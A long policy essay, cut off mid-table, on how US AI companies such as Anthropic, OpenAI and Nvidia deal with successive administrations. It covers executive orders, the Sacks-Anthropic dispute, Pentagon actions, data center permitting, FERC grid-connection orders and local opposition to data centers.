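# Should American AI Companies Engage Productively with Whichever Government Is in Power?

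## What does it mean to engage with whichever government is in power?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable AI systems in the United States regularly sell software to the federal government, argue with it about rules and send their chief executives to its meetings. Control of the government changes every few years, and recent presidents have wanted quite different things from AI. So each company has to decide, openly or by habit, how much its willingness to work with the government should depend on who won the last election.

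On one view, engaging with whichever government is in power requires very little of a company. The company should by default maintain a working relationship with each administration, meaning the president and the executive branch, whatever the party. This relationship is productive engagement, which means regular dealings with officials that aim at some result, such as advice on a rule, a safety test, a contract or a permit, while the company remains free to disagree.

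### What the proposal asks of a company

Engagement concerns what the law leaves open, such as whether a company lets a federal agency test a model before release when no statute requires it. This is different from obeying the law, which a company must do under every administration, even if it never meets the administration's officials.

Engaging with a government is also different from endorsing a president or funding a party. An endorsement is a statement about who should hold office. A company that tests its models with a federal agency makes no such statement, though the work may look like one. Political money given to a candidate or a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) is meant to influence who governs. In practice, engagement and political support overlap. Between the 2024 election and the inauguration, the law and policy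 site Just Security reported gifts of $1 million each to Donald Trump's inaugural fund from Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman also said of Trump that he was "eager to support his efforts" on AI. An inaugural fund is not a campaign, and a donor can call the gift a courtesy to the incoming president, but a company can engage with each government by default without making such a gift.

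A default policy is a presumption that holds unless a stated reason overrides it. An unconditional rule to work with every administration would oblige a company to continue no matter what officials asked of it, and officials who knew that would have little reason to heed its objections. A default only requires an executive who wants to break off dealings to give a reason other than dislike of the president's party, such as an unlawful order or a demand that crosses a red line, meaning a use the company said in advance it would refuse.

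It's hard to tell whether a company really holds such a default until power changes hands, because until then a company that engages only with presidents it likes will look the same. The large American developers have been fairly consistent across administrations, at least in signing voluntary agreements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered the federal government to use in place of "AI".) All but xAI had signed voluntary safety commitments for Joe Biden three years earlier. Signing was easy both times because both documents were voluntary, though Trump called his "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI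 executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

### Four postures

Engagement is one of four broad stances a company can take toward an administration. The stances overlap, and a company can take different ones toward different agencies at the same time.

The most hostile approach is opposition, in which a company treats the administration as an adversary and fights it in court or in public. Anthropic opposed one department in 2026, when it fought the Pentagon in court over military use of its models. A frontier developer (one whose models are among the most capable) would find it much harder to oppose the whole executive branch, because so many permissions and contracts go through it.

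A company that keeps the government at arm's length complies with the law, answers the government's questions and seeks nothing from it. OpenAI kept roughly this distance from the US military until late 2024. According to Just Security, the company declined military work until shortly before December 4 of that year, when it announced a partnership with the defence contractor Anduril to put AI into the Pentagon's counterdrone systems.

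Engagement means seeking results from officials and disagreeing with them publicly. Within about two months in the summer of 2025, Anthropic took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigned against an administration-backed ban on state AI laws.

Under alignment, a company adopts the administration's programme as its own and ties its success to it. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that the industry as a whole had reached this point by October 2026. Trump and the AI companies had "fused their futures", so that they would share any success and could not disown a failure. That probably overstates how closely some of the companies were tied to him. When Amodei signed the September accord, he told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility"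 for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. To judge whether a company is aligned, an outsider can check whether it still says publicly where it disagrees, and whether it would lose much without this particular president's favour.

### Who holds which power

"Working with the government" suggests a single counterpart. An AI company actually faces at least six, with different powers over it:

- The White House sets policy by executive order, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders in a day. It can also summon chief executives and ask for promises. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Trump's June 2026 order on AI for resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Rulemaking is the process in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments, so a company that dislikes a decision made outside it has fewer places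 to object.
- The Commerce Department controls exports and houses CAISSI, the body that tests AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, a step that Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, treats as unprecedented. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing the administration's unpublished framework for new models as a de facto licensing system.
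- The Pentagon is a customer, and a big enough customer can regulate through its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, makes this point in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026): the agency that negotiates the contract ends up making policy for the whole administration. The Pentagon can also issue a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts government use of its products.
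- Congress writes the statutes and can preempt state law, meaning override it. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do that and would also create a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A House draft from a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, would preempt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
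- The courts decide whether all the others have stayed within the law.
- The states pass AI laws of their own where Congress has not stopped them, and together with local governments they decide a good deal about where data centers can go.

These bodies disagree often enough that "the government in power" can be ambiguous. Sometimes parts of a single administration disagree. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court while, as Axios reported, the White House had begun to improve relations with the company, and other agencies were looking for ways around the Pentagon's position. A company that wanted to cooperate with the administration at that time would have had to choose which part of it to cooperate with.

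The president can also be at odds with his own party in Congress. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban on state AI laws out of Trump's main budget bill. A company that opposed the ban disagreed with the White House but agreed with nearly every senator of both parties. But Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws.

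After the November 2026 midterms the split will run between the elected branches, because Democrats are set to take both chambers of Congress in January under a Republican president, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note. Companies saw this coming. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described industry leaders in early October enjoying a warm welcome at the White House while bracing for a Democratic Congress. When Altman said that companies should trust the democratic process and not stop working for the government because of who runs it, the title of one response contained the obvious difficulty: Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

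One reason to limit the default to engaging with the administration is that an administration has officials a company can meet and sign contracts with, which "the government" in the abstract does not. But a company that treats the president's wishes as the government's takes his side whenever Congress, a court or a state disagrees with him, possibly without noticing. Under a sensible version of the default, the company would also talk to Congress and the states, and could lobby the Senate against a White House proposal without breaching the default.

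### From Biden to Trump

The first large test of company attitudes came under President Biden. In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies asked for another meeting on cybersecurity threats. On July 21, those four companies plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection agreed to the eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

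Some of the pledges were concrete. The companies promised to have their systems tested, partly by independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing them. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They would also let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, develop watermarking or another way for users to recognise AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. The remaining pledges were looser. The companies would share information about risks with each other and with governments, research bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

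Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as an interim step before government action, with an executive order on the way and legislation to follow. Until then, the pledges were unenforceable. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) pointed out that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies to their commitments.

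Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. It lasted fifteen months, until Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, describes the revocation, which was part of an order cancelling a long list of Biden's actions. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

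No executive order could revoke the 2023 pledges, because they belonged to the companies, but the administration that had asked for them was gone and its successor wanted speed. Just Security pointed out before the inauguration that Trump's first administration had issued its own orders on trustworthy AI in 2019 and 2020, that Biden had built on them, and that federal agencies had practices and guidance that would outlast a repeal. Companies could therefore still find people in government to discuss testing and security with.

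The companies adjusted mostly by changing what they emphasized. In 2023 they had joined the president in talking about safety, security and trust. By the end of 2024 Altman was talking about making sure "America stays ahead", and in 2025 Anthropic also put American leadership at the front of its public statements. Some of this was surely sincere, since export controls and competition with China were already issues under Biden. But a company's public statements are weak evidence of its views, because they tend to change with the administration.

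### The Sacks dispute and Amodei's statement

Anthropic adjusted less smoothly than its rivals. The quarrel that followed led to the fullest statement any of these companies has made about how a company should engage with an administration it partly disagrees with.

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", powerful and hard to predict. On October 14 David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his AI and crypto "czar", replied on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulators toward its own interests. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).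 Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A week later, Amodei (2025) answered at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Most of the statement is about agreement with the administration. Amodei lists the two-year, $200 million Pentagon agreement from July, Anthropic's offer of its model Claude to federal agencies for $1, and Claude's use on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He says Anthropic praised Trump's AI Action Plan and backed the president's efforts to expand energy supply, and that he had a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He mentions hires from both parties and an advisory council that includes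 former senior Trump officials. He twice quotes or paraphrases Vice President JD Vance with approval.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) summarized Anthropic's claimed alignment with the White House in four items: federal contracts, support for the action plan, the hiring of former Trump officials, and a preference for a national AI standard. Only the support for the action plan and the preference for a national standard are positions on policy. A contract shows that an agency wants the product, and a hire shows that the company wants access or expertise, so the list is weaker evidence of shared policy than it looks.

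Amodei gives less space to his disagreements, which concern three issues. He objects to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which he calls a "single proposed amendment", because it would have stopped the states from acting without creating a federal rule instead. Anthropic also supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols for frontier models. He says AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, although he would prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones. Finally, he thinks the real danger to American leadership comes from "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", and he cites Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies on this point.

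Amodei's rule is that Anthropic says so when it agrees with officials, and "when we don't, we propose an alternative for consideration". The company can show that it followed this rule on state laws, because Amodei had proposed a federal transparency standard months earlier. On chips, he objects but offers no alternative, apart from the example of Anthropic's own refusal to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. He also never mentions in the statement that the administration was allowing some of the chip sales he objects to, so a reader who knew nothing else might think that he and Trump agreed about chips.

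The statement has other omissions. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, recalls that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", that Anthropic had repeatedly opposed the moratorium, and that it was the only major lab to back SB 53. A month earlier, TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* had reported on his warnings about letting this administration control advanced AI. A good part of the statement rebuts the accusation that Claude leans left, with a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute as the main evidence. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the whole text as a reassurance to an angry White House, which seems partly right. But a company whose only aim was to placate Sacks would have dropped its positions on SB 53 and chips, and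 Amodei restated both.

SB 53 offers evidence both for and against the charge of capture. The usual worry is that big firms will ask for rules that they can afford and small ones cannot. SB 53 exempts every company with annual revenue under $500 million, which answers most of the complaint about startups. (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* describes the threshold as one of profit; Amodei's own text says gross revenue.) But Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption, so a company helped to write the law that regulates it. That kind of involvement makes capture possible, but it is also what engagement consists of, so anyone who wants companies to advise officials on rules has to accept advice from interested parties.

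Sacks also argued, more broadly, that a patchwork of state rules would slow American firms in a race with China. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan objected on democratic grounds that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. The word "sneak" is open to dispute, since an elected legislature passed SB 53, but one state's rules for the largest developers work as national rules when most of those developers have their headquarters there. Sacks denied singling Anthropic out. He pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use and said the company had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys".

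Amodei then tried to repair the relationship in person. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei met Trump administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington on December 4, 2025 to discuss AI policy and export controls. A company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" but named no result. Neither side had changed its position much. The administration still saw Anthropic as a drag on the race with China, and Anthropic still wanted strict controls on chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington the same week to argue against such controls to Trump and Republican lawmakers. He had gained more from his own engagement, winning a deal that let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in return for giving the government 15% of the revenue.

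Less than three months later, on February 27, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. His wording was so sweeping that Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, read it as an attempt to destroy the company.

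## Which energy and data center decisions can talks with Washington change?

AI companies and the last two presidents have disagreed less about energy than about any other subject. Even while quarreling with Sacks, Amodei listed Trump's plans for the energy supply among the things Anthropic supported. If productive engagement gets results on any subject, it should on this one. How much it achieves depends on how much of a data center's progress Washington controls, and on whether officials did anything at the companies' request that they wouldn't have done anyway.

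### From an empty site to a running data center

A one-gigawatt data center draws enough power for about 750,000 homes, according to the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

A data center developer first needs land. On private land, a county or city decides whether the zoning allows a data center, and federal officials normally have no say. On federal land, the federal government chooses the developer and sets the terms of the lease.

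The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own actions, such as leasing land or issuing a permit. A privately financed project on private land may not need this review. The developer will probably still need an air permit for its generators, which a state agency usually issues under federal rules, and an Army Corps of Engineers permit if the site includes protected wetlands.

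A developer can power a data center by building a gas plant beside it. State regulators matter most for that plant, though a federal agency reviews any new interstate pipeline. The federal government has much more control over nuclear power, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Construction takes years after that, so a new reactor can't help a developer who wants to open in 2028.

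Most developers also want a grid connection, even if they build their own power plant. The local utility and the regional grid operator study whether the lines can carry the new load and what upgrades it requires. The grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market, usually across several states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency whose members the president appoints, regulates interstate transmission and approves the grid operators' rules. States regulate retail power sales, and FERC had long let them regulate how customers connect to the grid as well.

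The president has more direct power over the price of equipment. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers, servers and chips from his "reciprocal" tariffs, but he kept and later doubled the tariffs on steel and aluminum, which go into transformers and buildings. A company needs no federal permission to install chips in an American data center. Export controls affect American data centers only indirectly, by changing how many chips foreign customers can buy.

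Congress sets taxes. Its July 2025 budget law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year, which is worth a lot to companies that spend billions of dollars on them. The Energy Department can lend money, mostly for energy projects.

For a privately financed data center on private land, Washington can probably help most through the rules for grid connection. It has far more power over federal land and nuclear plants, but most data centers under construction involve neither.

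### What the companies asked for

In September 2024 the Biden White House invited technology and energy executives, including Altman, Amodei, Huang and Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, to discuss power for AI. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had pitched officials on five-gigawatt data centers. The administration set up a task force on data center infrastructure, and on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141.

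*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites for frontier AI data centers. The departments were to choose tenants by the end of June 2025. The tenants would aim to start building by January 1, 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

A week later, on his second day in office, Trump stood beside Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison to announce Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help. But construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024 without his backing.

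The companies submitted written requests that March, when the administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Anthropic wanted the government to help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI proposed special economic zones with faster permits. On July 15, Trump attended a summit in Pittsburgh hosted by Pennsylvania senator Dave McCormick, where companies announced about $90 billion of investments in energy and data centers. Trump signed Executive Order 14318 eight days later.

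That order, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes Biden's in a single sentence. Trump had cancelled Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office but left this one in force for six months, and his Energy Department used the time to publish a list of 16 possible sites. The two orders overlap more than the revocation suggests:

| Subject | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
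|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy each find at least three sites and choose tenants by competition, using sixteen listed criteria | Interior and Energy authorise projects after consulting industry and Commerce; Defense leases land on bases by competition |
| Environmental review | One broad review of data centers, then further reviews that build on it; new exemptions for federal sites | New exemptions for large projects on any land; federal aid below half of a project's cost presumed not to trigger NEPA on its own |
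| Permits | A federal council may coordinate permits; agencies assign dedicated staff | The same council can put large projects on its fast track and publish their schedules |
| Water permits | The Army Corps lists nationwide permits that fit data centers and adds new ones | The Army reviews whether data centers need a nationwide permit of their own |
| Money | Tenants pay all costs; agencies check whether existing loan powers could help | Commerce starts an aid programme that could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives |
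| Power source | New clean power that matches the data center's use hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal; no mention of wind or solar |
| Grid connection | Energy collects data on spare capacity and helps plan upgrades near federal sites | No equivalent |
| Household bills | Applicants plan how to avoid raising them; Energy reports on prices | No equivalent |
| Model testing | Tenants agree to evaluations with the AI Safety Institute | No equivalent |
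| Labour and small firms | Labour standards count in choosing tenants; startups get access to spare computing power | No equivalent |

Trump's order kept most of the help that the Biden administration had offered companies and dropped most of the conditions. It retained land, exemptions from review, coordinated permits and water permits, and offered more money. It dropped the clean power requirement, the labour standards and the promise to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute evaluate models. A company that had worked with the Biden White House on permits therefore lost little when the president changed, but one that had hoped to see safety testing written into leases lost that completely.

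The change of president also gave officials more discretion. Biden's criteria for choosing a tenant covered financing, security, experience and effects on competition, among other things, although the two secretaries could set criteria aside. Trump's order lists no criteria and has the Interior and Energy secretaries consult Commerce about which companies should get land. A project qualifies for the order's benefits if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load or its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, so any frontier developer's gigawatt campus qualifies whatever officials think of the company. But four cabinet secretaries can designate other projects as they see fit. Good relations with officials would matter mostly for those designations and for getting federal land and money.

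### What happened on the federal sites

The Energy Department has made the most visible progress at old nuclear weapons sites. In March 2026 it announced a project at its former uranium enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. In July it picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and then chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah, Kentucky. The Paducah plan has a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, two gigawatts of gas generation and a large set of batteries. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

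According to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, the Department of Energy was still trying to complete and sign the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah in late August 2026. As far as public announcements show, none of the 16 listed sites had a data center under construction at that point. The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, whereas Biden's order aimed to have its first sites fully operating by the end of 2027. State utility regulators must also approve the power agreement, so the federal government can't complete the project alone, even on its own land and with a developer it chose.

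Companies that rely on official enthusiasm for a site can still be turned down. The department promoted two parcels in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at an industry day in October 2025 and asked for proposals by December 1. It rejected all the proposals it received, at least for now. A spokesman said the department was concentrating its resources on Ohio and Kentucky and gave no other reason.

The winners named at Paducah and Savannah River are an investment firm and a contractor, neither of which develops AI models. An AI company would probably benefit later, as a tenant or customer. It would then rely on its landlord's good relations with the government and might not need its own. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) notes that the administration also had its own reason to prefer federal land, which was to get around growing local opposition.

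### What FERC decided about grid connection

Biden's order had asked the Energy Department only to gather information on how large customers connect to the grid and publish a report. On October 23, 2025, Trump's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to write a single national rule for connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more. He attached fourteen principles, including standard studies, faster treatment for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained, and a requirement that new customers pay the full cost of the network upgrades they cause.

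On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of writing that rule. Each operator had 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose changes. FERC listed five subjects for reform: studying requests faster, keeping the costs of new lines off other customers, accommodating data centers that sit beside their own power plants, offering new kinds of service to flexible customers, and finding a way to study power plants built near the loads they serve.

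The law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* stresses how limited the orders were. They changed no operator's rules by themselves, and they covered only areas served by the six operators. FERC also declined to claim the broad power over customer connections that Wright's proposal had assumed. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that the commission had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted while keeping the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reported that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty".

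Limits on federal power then protected data centers in the region run by PJM, a grid operator whose territory stretches from New Jersey to parts of Illinois and includes northern Virginia. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

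Five grid operators submitted reforms to FERC in mid-November, which Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, calls sweeping. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review. Others focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and making costs visible (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A week later, FERC approved a separate plan by MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, to speed up studies of about 125 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage, which would otherwise have faced delays (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

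PJM's plan may not work. John Miller, who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that it would slow both new generation and customer connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). The association's members are companies that buy a lot of power, so they would presumably welcome the plan if they believed it would speed up the process.

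### The row over a federal "backstop"

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office asking for the tax credit for chip factories to be widened to cover AI servers, grid equipment and AI data centers. Congress had just raised that credit to 35% of the investment. OpenAI also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing.

Nine days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, meaning that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if a borrower failed. The reaction was hostile, and Friar withdrew the word the same evening. On November 6 Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government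 guarantees for its data centers. Critics then found the October letter. Altman replied that support for chip factories and other manufacturing was different from guaranteeing OpenAI's own debts. That distinction was fair for the guarantees but weaker for the tax credit, because OpenAI had asked in the letter for the credit to be extended to data centers.

OpenAI had about as much access as a company can have. Altman had launched Stargate at the White House, and Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department in July to start a programme of aid for data centers that could include loan guarantees and tax incentives. OpenAI's request still failed, partly because a tax credit needs approval from Congress, which no White House official can guarantee. The request was also large. Nvidia's Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, so a 35% credit on the whole investment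 would be roughly $19 billion per gigawatt.

Federal money reached the AI industry by another route that month. On November 18 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's output for twenty years. Officials seem to find it much easier to defend a loan for a power plant, which would be useful whoever bought the electricity, than a guarantee for one company's data centers.

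### What a year's delay costs

Paducah's $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts works out to about $56 billion per gigawatt, including at least some of the power supply. This is close to Huang's figure. He put Nvidia's share of that figure at about $35 billion.

The cost of a year's delay depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose the data center is complete and full of chips, but the grid connection is a year late. If the owner pays 8% on its capital, leaving $56 billion idle for a year costs about $4.5 billion. If the chips are useful for five years, the owner also loses a fifth of their value, or $7 billion, for a total of around $11.5 billion. As a check, Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of computing was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, or some $13 billion a year per gigawatt.

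Now suppose the delay comes at the start, while the developer waits for a study and has spent perhaps $2 billion on land, designs and deposits. Financing that for another year costs under $200 million. The developer also gives up a year's profit, which would be about $3.3 billion if a quarter of the $13 billion were profit. So an early delay costs maybe $3.5 billion, less than a third as much as a late one. (The 8%, the five years, the $2 billion and the profit margin are all assumptions, and a company racing its rivals might value a year far more highly.)

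*PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) projects that the grid operator's new process would take one year instead of two. If FERC, the federal regulator, approves the plan and the projection holds, a developer whose only obstacle is the interconnection study would save a year of the cheaper kind of delay, or about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. A developer who must wait longer than the current process takes for gas turbines or a state permit would save nothing.

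The new kinds of transmission service may be worth more. PJM's plan includes an interim service for customers willing to limit their use while the utility builds the permanent upgrades. SPP, the operator for the central plains, already has a similar service that can last up to seven years. Under either service, a finished data center could start running before the upgrades were complete. Avoiding this expensive kind of delay would save up to $11.5 billion for each year, minus the cost of shutting down or running backup generators when the grid is short of power.

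Half a year seems a reasonable guess for how much time FERC's orders would save a typical project in PJM's region. In most of Texas, including Abilene, they would save almost none, because the state's main grid operator isn't one of the six. The federal process is also slow. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days of its November filing, so the earliest likely approval is in March 2027, nearly seventeen months after Wright's letter.

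### Did the talks cause any of this?

There is some evidence that talks with companies influenced federal policy on connecting large electricity users to the grid. The law firm Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes Wright's directive as a response to the industry's call for "speed to power". FERC's staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments before the commission acted. The commission also promised to protect existing deals between utilities and large customers, the sort of detail that regulators might miss unless companies explain it.

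But officials had strong reasons of their own to act. Biden's order presents domestic AI infrastructure as a matter of national security. The Department of Energy (2026) credited Wright with starting the grid proceeding and said FERC's action served Trump's goal of "American energy dominance". Utilities, builders, gas producers and chipmakers wanted the same things as the AI companies, so the president would have heard the case for faster permits even if no AI executive had visited him.

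A better test is whether officials who initially opposed a decision changed their minds after talking to companies. This record has few such cases. Officials refused the backstop. FERC retreated from a uniform national rule, but the limits of its jurisdiction and the differences between regions explain that at least as well as anything AI companies told it. Dialogue most likely affected details and timing, while the general direction would have been similar without it. Those changes could still be worth billions of dollars, but most of the benefit comes through general rules, which help companies that stayed away from Washington as much as those that engaged closely with it.

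Wind and solar power are a harder test because the administration worked against the industry's need for electricity. The July 2025 budget law ended the main tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. The Interior Department added layers of approval for such projects on federal land. In December 2025 it halted five offshore wind farms already under construction. One was a 2.6-gigawatt project off Virginia, the state with the densest cluster of data centers in the world. At typical offshore wind speeds, it should average about one gigawatt, as much as the data center in the example uses. A judge let work resume in January 2026, so the delay was short, but developers now have to account for the risk of another.

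These policies surely cancelled part of the gain from faster permits and studies, though nobody can say how much without knowing which projects their sponsors will now drop. PJM says that new generation isn't arriving fast enough to keep up with demand and that the shortage is pushing up prices. A company that relies on the grid gets its study sooner but then competes for less power, while one with its own gas plant may be barely affected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had been among the country's largest corporate buyers of wind and solar power, so they had the expertise and the incentive to object. None of them seems to have opposed the administration on these policies as publicly as Anthropic did on state AI laws.

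## Can federal support overcome state and local opposition to data centers?

Most American data centers are built on private land, where a developer needs several approvals that no president can give. Those approvals became harder to get in 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and opponents won all but one, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). By then the White House had spent almost two years promoting the industry.

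### What states and towns decide

Zoning is usually the first obstacle. A city council or county board can refuse a data center or attach conditions about noise or distance from houses. In many places, residents who collect enough signatures can put the decision on the ballot instead. Several Ohio cities have now written bans into their charters, which work like local constitutions, so a future council would need voters' approval to allow a data center.

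Water is also mostly a state and local matter. In most western states, a large user needs a water right under state law. Elsewhere, a developer usually buys water from a local utility or gets a state permit to pump it. Cooling systems that recirculate their water need much less of it but generally use more electricity. A developer who uses them to reassure neighbours about their wells may therefore increase concern about power bills.

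States and counties also decide on tax breaks. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research by the watchdog Good Jobs First that Ruddock (2026) cites in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

The most complicated state power is over electricity bills. A state utility commission decides how much a utility may collect from its customers, including a profit on what it has built. It divides that sum among households, shops, factories and data centers, then sets prices for each group. Federal regulators set the charges for interstate transmission, but the state commission largely decides which local customers cover them. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in about ten, including Georgia. Democrats won two of Georgia's five seats in 2025, after a campaign in which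 data centers' effect on bills became a major issue. They won a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

### How one data center can raise or lower bills

A hypothetical utility serves one million households. Each uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the grid costs $500 million a year to own and maintain, so each household pays $500 a year for it, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then adds half as much electricity use as all the households combined. Except where noted in the table, the utility spreads the cost of the grid evenly over every kilowatt-hour it sells.

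| What happens | Yearly cost of the grid | Each household pays |
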